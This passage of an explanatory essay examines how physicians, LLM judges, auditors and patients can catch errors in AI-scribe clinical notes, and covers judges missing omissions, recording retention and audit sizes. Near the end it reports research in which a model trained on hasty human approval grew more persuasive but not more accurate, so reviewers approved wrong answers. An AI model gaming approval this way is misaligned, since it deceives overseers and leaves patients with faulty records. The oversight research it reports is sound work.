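| Examination | Could this visit have included the examination described? | 33 of 42 |
| Identity | Did anything establish the patient's name and sex? | 49 of 93 |
| Diagnosis | If the doctor told the patient what she thought was wrong, is it in the note? | 52 of 53 |
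| Plans | Does the note describe a proposed test or prescription as already done or issued? | 34 of 46 |

These groups contain 239 (81%) of the 295 highly important findings in the 17 groups that the audit identified. The list would work fairly well for Mr Marsh's draft. It would lead Dr Amin to the missing penicillin rash and the halved paracetamol dose, the two mistakes most likely to matter, but not to the invented smoking advice or the misplaced shoulder operation.

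However, the list only shows her where to look. If the note mentions no allergy and she remembers none, she may move on, but she needs to open the transcript or ask Mr Marsh. The list also reflects three products as they were in the summer of 2026. All the findings about missing diagnoses came from one of them, and a scribe connected to the patient's record should rarely invent a name. A clinic would do better with a list based on its own product's errors, updated whenever the maker changes the model. Fox and colleagues have not tested whether the list helps signers catch more errors.

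Nawab (2026), in *VERIFY*, proposes a more formal routine that consists of a six-item check the physician performs when signing, a four-tier ranking of errors by potential harm, and questions to ask vendors before adopting a scribe. Nawab based it on published reports of errors such as invented medications, examination findings that nobody observed and statements attributed to the wrong person. O'Kane and colleagues suggest a similar checklist for dentists, which includes the tooth number, left or right side, consent, medicines and units.

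Checklists have a mixed record elsewhere in medicine. In a 2009 study by Haynes and colleagues, deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% when eight hospitals introduced a surgical safety checklist. A 2014 study by Urbach and colleagues found no significant change after 101 Ontario hospitals adopted such checklists. A likely explanation is that some teams ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Dr Amin could do that with a six-item list too, especially on the fiftieth note.

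Software can also highlight suspicious words. *QE4PE* (2025) tested this with editors correcting machine translations, some of which contained critical errors that the researchers had planted. The editors corrected 16% to 20% more of these errors when they had highlights. Most of the highlighting methods marked more than 62% of the planted errors, but only one marked all of them. An editor who relies on highlights may read the unmarked text less carefully.

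*Cross-model disagreement as a reference-free signal for prioritizing human review* suggests comparing the output of several speech recognition models and sending a person the passages where they disagree. If one model transcribes "16 hours" and another transcribes "ten minutes", a clinician could replay those few seconds. This would not catch an error that all the models make, or a fact that is in the transcript but missing from the note.

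### Blanks that someone has to fill

Bracketed placeholders in AI-drafted police reports show where information is missing, which links can't do. Axon's *Draft One* brochure states that officers must "fill in the blanks" before they sign and submit a report. The brochure also describes a screen that shows the draft beside the transcript and video, so an officer with access to the footage could check it to complete a blank.

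If an officer deletes a placeholder without adding anything, the report reads as if nothing was missing, and a supervisor who sees only the final version can't tell whether the officer considered the question. A stricter design would have the officer supply the detail, state that they didn't observe it, or state that they don't remember, and would keep the answer with the report. An officer in a hurry could still choose "don't remember" every time, but the department could see that pattern and ask about it.

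A scribe could do something similar for Dr Amin. If it detected no examination findings, it could add "Examination: no findings recorded", and she would type in "chest clear". If it detected no mention of allergies, it could prompt her to record whether Mr Marsh had none, she hadn't asked, or she wasn't sure. Knowing that she hadn't asked or wasn't sure would be much more useful to the urgent-care doctor than reading "none" or no mention of allergies.

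Such prompts work only for predictable information. The software can prompt for allergies and examinations in every visit because most notes need them. It can't leave a blank for an unusual fact, such as a patient's recent trip abroad, unless it has identified that fact as important. Also, if Dr Amin had to dismiss ten irrelevant prompts in every note, she would probably start dismissing them without reading them.

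### Checking before the patient leaves

It may be easiest for Dr Amin to check the draft with Mr Marsh himself, as long as he is still in the room. A draft takes about a minute to appear, and she needs about 45 seconds to read it. Waiting for and reading the drafts for twenty patients would take 35 minutes over the day, of which 15 would replace reading she should do later anyway. She could spend some of the waiting time on a prescription or a referral.

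She could also read the draft aloud. At 150 words a minute, a 168-word note takes just over a minute, or about 22 minutes for twenty patients. Mr Marsh could then say that she had left out the penicillin, or that he thought she had told him to take two tablets. He could notice either mistake without a transcript, and he has a strong interest in having both corrected.

Reading information back already helps in other parts of medicine. Barenfanger and colleagues (2004) studied hospital laboratory staff who telephoned test results and asked the recipients to repeat them. The staff found errors in 29 of 822 calls (3.5%) and could correct them at once. But a test result is much shorter than a medical note, and the caller can check the answer against a screen. Mr Marsh has only his memory, and he may hesitate to contradict his doctor.

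Some Toronto doctors in Huang and colleagues' study sum up the visit aloud for the scribe, and they think this also helps patients understand what was said. A doctor who does this recalls the visit for herself before she sees the software's version. If she forgets something, the patient can add it, and the recording captures the correction. O'Kane and colleagues also recommend restating key details aloud to confirm them.

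Some information doesn't belong in a spoken summary. A doctor may want to record a suspicion of cancer before she is ready to discuss it, and a patient may have brought a relative who shouldn't hear the whole note. Some visits are also short of time. One Toronto doctor at a walk-in clinic spent two to five minutes of a 10- to 15-minute appointment explaining the scribe to new patients.

Checking even earlier, during the conversation, seems to cause more trouble. Some scribes display a live transcript, and Huang and colleagues found that doctors occasionally paused the conversation to correct it, even though many transcript errors would never have reached the note. No published trial appears to have compared signing before the patient leaves with signing at lunch or in the evening, so the best time to review is still a matter of judgement.

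### Keeping or deleting the recording

Dr Amin can use links, transcript searches and replays only if the clinic keeps the source at least until she signs. GAO notes that some tools may store no recordings or transcripts, and that retention practices vary between vendors. *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations* cites Gerke and Simon, who found no common standard for how commercial scribes handle audio, transcripts and notes. Dr Amin may therefore no longer be able to check her notes when her clinic changes suppliers.

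There are good reasons to delete recordings. GAO warns about breaches of personal information, and a recording contains much more of it than a note does. Huang and colleagues point out that patients mention spouses, children and friends who never agreed to a recording. They add that lawyers or investigators could request the transcript in a malpractice case or a complaint, and that its status relative to the official record is unsettled. A doctor might reasonably fear that someone will search the recording for a careless remark to use against her, even if the note and the treatment were sound.

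Keeping recordings may also change what patients are willing to say. O'Kane and colleagues describe a study in which 81.6% of patients consented to a scribe after a brief explanation, but only 55.3% did so after a fuller one that covered data storage and the companies involved. Some patients said they would censor themselves. One of the Toronto doctors had a patient who didn't want a sensitive conversation recorded even after the doctor promised to delete the recording. If patients leave out important facts because the clinic keeps recordings, the conversations Dr Amin has on record will be less useful.

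*Using ambient AI in clinical consultations*, however, argues that transcripts should be available for clinical audits, because they show the reasoning and patient preferences behind a decision more directly than notes do. Deletion also makes disputes harder to settle. A recording might prove that Dr Amin gave the right dose, which would protect her and inform Mr Marsh. California requires police to keep the first draft of a report and a record of any footage used, but medical confidentiality makes it harder to justify keeping everything for as long as the note exists.

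Clinics can choose something in between, depending on who needs to check the note.

| What the clinic keeps | Dr Amin at half past twelve | An auditor a month later | The urgent-care doctor in the spring |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recording or transcript once the draft is ready | Has only her memory | Has no source | Has only the note |
| Both until she signs | Can use links and search | Has no source | Has only the note |
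| Both for 60 days | Can use links and search | Can compare the note with the source | Probably has only the note |
| Both for as long as the note | Can use links and search | Can compare the note with the source | Could check an allergy, if she had access and time |

Keeping the source until the note is signed lets Dr Amin check the note against it, with relatively little loss of privacy. Keeping it for a fixed period of a few weeks would also protect against a hasty signature and give Mr Marsh time to read his note and question it.

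A clinic could also try to reduce the risk by keeping only the passages that support statements in the note. This would preserve Dr Amin's instruction about paracetamol but delete Mr Marsh's remark about penicillin, because no statement links to it. The clinic could instead keep complete recordings of a random sample of visits, say one in 20. It could then estimate how often its notes omit allergies while storing far fewer private conversations, but it would probably delete Mr Marsh's recording.

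## Checks that do not depend on the signer

Dr Amin has no time to compare every draft with its transcript, but an LLM judge, a second language model that reads a draft alongside its source and flags problems, can do it in seconds. *Artificial Authority*, a review of these judges in healthcare, describes one that evaluated summaries of patients' records in 22 seconds each, while physicians took about ten minutes. Its scores agreed closely with the physicians' scores. Clinics can also have other people check the notes, including patients. All these checks can work even when Dr Amin signs without reading, but they differ a good deal in which errors they find.

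### Judges overlook omissions

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a companion to the audit by Fox and colleagues, tested judges on pairs of notes that differed by one planted error. The error was an addition or alteration in 202 pairs and a missing fact in 293. The researchers measured how often a judge scored the flawed note lower, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 0.5.

The study tested eight judge designs. Each judge either checked only that the transcript supported the note or also looked for missing information. It gave either a yes or no or a score, and answered either once or eight times. The designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

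Omissions are harder to detect in a clinic, which has only one version of each note. The best design flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete notes, a difference that could be due to chance. Two other designs flagged over 40% of the notes with omissions, but also about 32% of the complete ones.

The researchers think a model asked "is anything missing?" has nothing to examine, just as Dr Amin had no statement about penicillin to click on. Giving one judge more room to reason raised its score on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67, but it also got better at finding additions, so the gap between the two remained. A model from another developer did better overall but had the same weakness, scoring 0.96 on additions and alterations and 0.68 on omissions.

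### Listing the facts first

Judges found more omissions when the researchers split the task in two. A model first listed the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, then checked the note for each one. This replaced a vague question about what was missing with specific ones, such as whether the note mentioned a reaction to penicillin.

Suppose the transcript of Mr Marsh's visit contains only a few remarks. Mr Marsh says he has had a cough for ten days, felt feverish last night and once got a rash from penicillin. Dr Amin says Mr Marsh has a virus, doesn't need an antibiotic and can take two 500 mg paracetamol tablets up to four times a day. The software lists these facts, removes any duplicates, grades each by importance and checks the draft.

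| Fact in the transcript | Importance | In the draft? |
|---|---|---|
| Cough for ten days | Critical | Yes |
| Feverish last night | Supporting | Yes |
| Rash after penicillin | Critical | No |
| Probably a virus, no antibiotic needed | Critical | Yes |
| Two 500 mg paracetamol tablets, up to four times a day | Critical | Partly |

The software flags a note if any critical fact is absent. Dr Amin would see a message that names the penicillin rash and quotes Mr Marsh's remark, so she could correct the note without searching the transcript. This rule might not flag the paracetamol, because the note partly covers it. It would also miss the smoking advice, because nobody mentioned smoking and so it isn't on the list. A clinic would also need an ordinary judge to catch additions.

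Flagging individual facts works better than giving the note an overall score. The lists in the study had about 38 facts each, so one missing allergy lowered a note's score by less than three percentage points. Even complete notes averaged only 95.3%.

The researchers tested this method as a series of separate steps and as one long prompt to a single model. The separate steps cost $0.45 a note and show which fact is missing. The single prompt costs about a tenth as much but returns only a score.

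| Method | Notes tested | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Other notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary judge | Planted errors | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Separate steps | Planted errors | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single prompt | Planted errors | 36.9% | 6.2% |
| Best ordinary judge | Real scribe products | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Separate steps | Real scribe products | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single prompt, with a new cut-off | Real scribe products | 32.2% | 5.2% |

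Both methods raised many more flags on real notes because those notes leave out more than the test notes did. Before the researchers reset its cut-off, the single prompt flagged 44.2% of notes in which the earlier audit had found nothing. Some of those flags may have been correct, since that audit was strict about what it counted.

Suppose 150 of a clinic's 1,000 notes have an omission. With the new cut-off, the single prompt would flag about 48 of them and miss about 102. It would also flag about 44 of the 850 notes with no omission. Both methods did poorly when a fact was missing from its proper place but repeated elsewhere in the note. Of 57 such test notes, the separate steps flagged none and the single prompt flagged four.

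The researchers, again from Composo, designed the fact-listing steps themselves, but they have published the test notes and prompts, so others can repeat the comparison. A physician on the team, who didn't know which method had produced which result, agreed with the fact-listing steps on all ten notes where their result differed from the best ordinary judge's.

In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, clinicians chose the key facts, and a group of models voted on whether a hospital summary included each one. The models agreed with a panel of seven physicians with a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement that corrects for chance) of 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single expert. Models therefore seem able to check a summary against a good list of facts. Dr Amin could write such a list after each visit, but she would leave out whatever she had already forgotten.

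### Flags that clinicians dispute

Judges also raise false alarms, and doctors who see too many may start dismissing them unread. In *Objectify, Don't Delete* (2026), only 57% of the sentences that a judge flagged as hallucinated were hallucinations according to clinicians' labels. Most of the others were normal ways of writing up a visit, such as the standard wording for an examination that found nothing wrong.

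A more permissive judge raises fewer false alarms but may let a real addition through. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), by a company that makes documentation software, first had a judge flag anything the transcript didn't state, which gave an average hallucination rate of 35.2%. When the judge also accepted reasonable clinical inferences, the rate fell to 9.1%, close to the 10.4% that human annotators found. However, the inferences it accepted included a plan to consider referring the patient to a specialist, which the physician had never mentioned. The plan followed medical guidelines, but a later reader would take it as the physician's own.

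Clinicians disagree even more about omissions. *CARE* (2026) describes a system with separately calibrated flags for hallucinations and omissions. The system flagged 88% of the sentences that clinicians had identified as hallucinated. On one set of notes, its average loss from unflagged omissions was 6.7% by one clinician's labels and 21.0% by another's.

### Checking against the patient's record

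When there is no recording, software can compare a document with the patient's existing record. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on summaries of hospital stays. The system splits a summary into statements, searches the record for facts relevant to each, and uses a language model to judge whether the record supports it. One AI-written summary gave worsening septic shock as the reason a patient had a breathing tube. The record showed that doctors had inserted it for a procedure, so the system marked the statement as unsupported.

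The best version matched the clinicians' consensus on 92.7% of sentences in AI-written summaries. Fox and colleagues report 93.2% for the version published in 2026. Individual clinicians agreed with each other on only 84.7% of such sentences.

These figures are less impressive than they look, because most statements are true and easy to confirm. In one example from the study, the record supported 27 of 30 statements, so a system that approved everything would have been right on 90% of them. When at least one clinician considered a statement unsupported, the clinicians agreed only about a third of the time. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) have released the final set of 13,070 statements with the clinicians' labels in *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*, so other researchers can test their systems on the disputed ones.

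The system doesn't look for omissions, and it would be of little use for Mr Marsh's first visit because he is new to the practice and his record would contain nothing to check most of the draft against. By the spring, the record would include the note Dr Amin signed, and the system treats everything in the record as true. If a later draft included the claim that Mr Marsh had already had advice about smoking, her note would appear to confirm it.

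### Errors that the drafter and the judge share

A judge model is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the model that wrote the draft. Suppose the drafting model makes 100 errors and the judge usually misses 30% of errors. About 30 errors remain if the two models' weaknesses are unrelated, but the judge might miss 70 if both models tend to misread the same remarks.

Several studies suggest that such overlap is common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), LLM judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of automated judge, so even switching to a different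 kind of judge may not help much. These studies didn't measure how often a judge shares a scribe's errors, but they are a reason for clinics to ask vendors which model does the checking. In the *VeriFact* preprint, the same model wrote the summaries and judged them.

The judge and the drafter usually share a transcript too, so a speech recognition error can get past both. Even when a judge flags a problem, it may misidentify the cause. In *Objectify, Don't Delete*, six disputed flags came from errors in speech recognition or in identifying the speaker, which the judge had attributed to the drafting model. One flag concerned a non-existent 4 mg dose of Lasix, a diuretic. A judge that made its own transcript from the audio would be less likely to repeat these errors.

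### A second person with the recording

A human checker can replay unclear speech and doesn't share a model's error patterns. Nuance, the company behind the AI scribe DAX, once had trained staff check each draft before the doctor saw it, so notes took hours to arrive. Newer AI scribes deliver a draft in about a minute by skipping this step.

Transcriptionists in the dictation study removed 91% of clinically significant errors, but they only had to match a doctor's own words. Omissions from a summary are harder to find. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites the research behind *CARE*, in which clinicians who had the source beside them found 50.4% of omissions. A second reader who did as well would miss about half the omissions, but would still find more than any automated method in the companion study did with few false alarms.

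Careful human checking is also slow. For the *VeriFact* preprint, clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling 13,290 statements, with three clinicians per statement. That is about 2.4 minutes per label, or 73 minutes for one clinician to check a summary with 30 statements. The clinicians had to search entire hospital records, so a reader with one 15-minute transcript would be much faster, but few clinics could pay for this on every visit.

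Two readers who work separately can also estimate how many errors both have missed. Suppose the first finds 30 errors in a batch of notes and the second finds 25, including 15 of the same ones. The second reader found half of the first reader's errors. If she also found half of all the errors, there must be about 50:

total errors ≈ (30 × 25) ÷ 15 = 50

Together the two readers found 40 errors, so about ten remain. This estimate assumes that each error is equally easy to find, but both readers will tend to miss the same difficult ones, so the true number is probably higher.

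### How many notes to audit

An audit of a random sample costs far less than a second reader for every note, though it can only estimate an overall error rate. The number of notes it needs depends on the error rate, *p*, and the margin of error, *d*. For 95% confidence:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

If about 5% of signed notes contain a serious error and the clinic wants to know the rate to within two percentage points with 95% confidence, it needs to check about 456 notes (1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.02²). At ten minutes each, the checks would take 76 hours.

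Physicians rated fewer drafts than that in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*. Even if the sample had been random, the true rate of serious errors could plausibly be between about 3% and 8%.

A small audit can be falsely reassuring. If 5% of notes have a serious error, a clinic that checks 20 notes a month will find none in more than a third of months. If it checks 300 notes and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%, because at a rate of 1% the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. That limit assumes that the auditors notice every error, and it rises to about 2% if they catch half.

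Auditors need much larger samples to find rare errors. If a scribe leaves out an allergy in one visit in 500, they would have to check about 1,500 notes to have a 95% chance of catching it at least once. They could save time by using software to pick out visits in which someone mentions an allergy, a medicine or a rash, and checking only those.

An overall rate can also hide problems for particular patients. Ekstrom suggests first auditing speech recognition errors by language, accent and dialect, then errors in identifying speakers, and finally omissions from the notes. If 5% of a clinic's visits involve an interpreter, a random sample of 456 notes would include only about 23 from those visits. The clinic would have to deliberately sample more of them to learn whether its scribe handles them badly.

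Clinics should also repeat the audit when the vendor changes the model. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in serious errors from 5% to 10%, a clinic needs about 435 notes, with their recordings, from before the change and about 435 from after it.

### Patients who read their notes

Mr Marsh was in the room, has only one visit to remember, and already knows about his penicillin rash. US rules have given most patients prompt online access to their notes since 2021. If he reads his notes, he can correct mistakes that a busy doctor or an auditor might miss, including some about facts nobody mentioned during the visit.

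Patients found many mistakes in their notes even before AI scribes were common. Bell, Delbanco and colleagues (2020) surveyed patients at three US health systems. Of the 22,889 who had read at least one visit note in the previous year, 21% reported a mistake, and 42% of those patients considered it serious. Many patients had read several notes, so the rate per note would be lower. In an earlier pilot by some of the same researchers, patients and carers sent 260 reports about notes through an online form. About a fifth described a possible mistake, and clinicians who reviewed the safety concerns thought about two thirds of them were definitely or possibly valid.

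Patients can be wrong too, and may disagree with a diagnosis that the doctor meant to record. They are likely to miss some omissions, for the same reason doctors do. Mr Marsh might read about his cough and paracetamol and think the note was fine. He would have a better chance of noticing an omission if the clinic sent him a message with the question "Are these all your allergies?" above a blank list. The clinic would need someone to deal with his reply, and this check would still miss patients who never open their notes, perhaps because they are very ill or don't read English well.

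The person described in a police report usually has no chance to correct it before a prosecutor reads it.

### Planting errors to test signers

A clinic can also plant errors and count how many the signer catches. Airports have tested security staff this way since the 1990s. Software projects an image of a gun or a knife onto the X-ray of a real bag, records whether the screener notices and then reveals that it was a test.

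Planted errors may also make people more vigilant. Wolfe and colleagues showed that people often miss rare targets, and found in 2007 that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people find rare ones afterwards. If Dr Amin's drafts resemble those at UC Davis, she already sees about one serious error a day, so planting one a day would roughly double that. The extra practice might help her, but her score on the planted errors could then overstate how well she would do without them.

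The clinic would need a long time to measure one doctor's detection rate. If Dr Amin caught 12 of 30 planted errors, her measured rate would be 40%, but her true rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 58%. Unlike Axon's sentence about squirrels, the planted errors should resemble those that audits find, including omissions.

Planting errors in live medical records is much riskier than the airport test. The gun exists only on the screener's display, so nobody carries it onto a plane if she misses it. If Dr Amin misses a planted error, the software must restore the correct text before anyone else can read the note. A software fault could leave a false dose in the record, or fail to restore an allergy that the clinic had removed for the test. Patients haven't agreed to take that risk to help train staff. Doctors should at least know that the clinic runs such tests, but then they might dismiss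 a real error as a planted one.

Clinics can avoid most of these problems by using copies. Dr Amin could review altered drafts of her recent visits on a separate screen that can't save to the record. The simulated visits that Raka and colleagues propose would be just as safe for patients. With both methods, reviewers know they are in an exercise, so they may catch a smaller share of errors in their ordinary work.

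### Judging summaries of unread books

AI developers have also needed people to judge work that was too long to check. Wu and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI trained a model to summarise whole books with feedback from people who hadn't read the books. The model summarised short passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. At each level, a person compared the new summary only with the passage or summaries it came from.

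Summarizing the book passage by passage made the task manageable, but it could hide omissions. If the model left an important letter out of its summary of one passage, someone judging the summary of the whole book would have no way to know the letter existed. Some of the finished summaries were nearly as good as human ones, but most were clearly worse.

Saunders and colleagues (2022), also at OpenAI, trained models to write critiques of summaries. People who saw these critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who didn't. This is encouraging for LLM judges, since a specific criticism gives a person something to check.

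Later research has shown that such help is weaker at catching omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* describes *AbsenceBench* (2025), in which language models compared an original text with an edited copy. The models found insertions well but did far worse at finding deletions, even though they had both versions. The paper also cites a 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, in which models reviewed answer keys with planted defects and caught inserted items six to seven times as often as missing ones. Critiques from such models would mostly help people find errors already visible on the page.

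Wen and colleagues (2025) found that training a model on human approval can make the reviewer's job harder. Their model was trained on the approval of people who had only a few minutes to check its answers. It became more persuasive but no more accurate, and people approved its wrong answers more often. A scribe vendor could create the same problem by training its model to produce drafts that doctors leave unedited. If Dr Amin signs a draft without noticing that the penicillin is missing, the vendor would count her signature as evidence that the draft was good.

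### Whether extra checks make signers careless

If Dr Amin knows that a judge, an auditor and Mr Marsh may all check the note, she may read it less carefully. Experiments give her clinic reason to worry. In simulated flights, Skitka and colleagues (2000) found that two-person crews made as many automation-related errors as people who worked alone. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 people look for defects in images of circuit boards. Half believed that a robot had already checked the boards. Towards the end, this group found an average of 3.3 of the five defects that the robot had missed, compared with 4.2 for people who worked alone. Both groups spent about the same time on the task, so a clinic that monitored reading time might not notice this kind of lapse.

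An added check's effect on the record depends on which errors it can find. Suppose Dr Amin catches 40% of additions and 40% of omissions. Her clinic adds a judge that catches 90% of additions but only 5% of omissions. She then checks less carefully and catches 20% of each. The figures in the table hold if she and the judge miss errors independently.

| | Dr Amin alone | With a judge, if she stays as careful | With a judge, if she relaxes |
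|---|---|---|---|
| Additions caught | 40% | 94% | 92% |
| Omissions caught | 40% | 43% | 24% |

The judge more than makes up for her lapse on additions, but many more omissions reach the record. If four fifths of the errors are omissions, she and the judge together catch about 38% of all errors, slightly fewer than she caught alone. A fact-listing check would narrow this gap. A clinic that buys a judge to spot hallucinations may not realise its notes have become less complete.

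How the software presents its results could matter as much as their accuracy. A green tick on every unflagged note would mislead Dr Amin. Suppose 15% of notes have an omission, and the software flags 24.6% of those and 2.7% of the rest, as the separate fact-listing steps did on test notes. An unflagged note would still have a 12% chance of an omission, so the missing flag should barely reassure her. The software could instead show only the problems it finds, and only after she has finished her own review.

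Sample audits are less likely than a judge to make signers careless, because they give no reassurance about the note being signed. Signers who expect feedback on the errors they missed may even become more careful. Researchers could test how a judge affects signers by giving it to a random half of a group of doctors and planting both additions and omissions in simulated drafts. The experiment would need to run for weeks, since doctors may start to rely on the judge only after it has been right many times.
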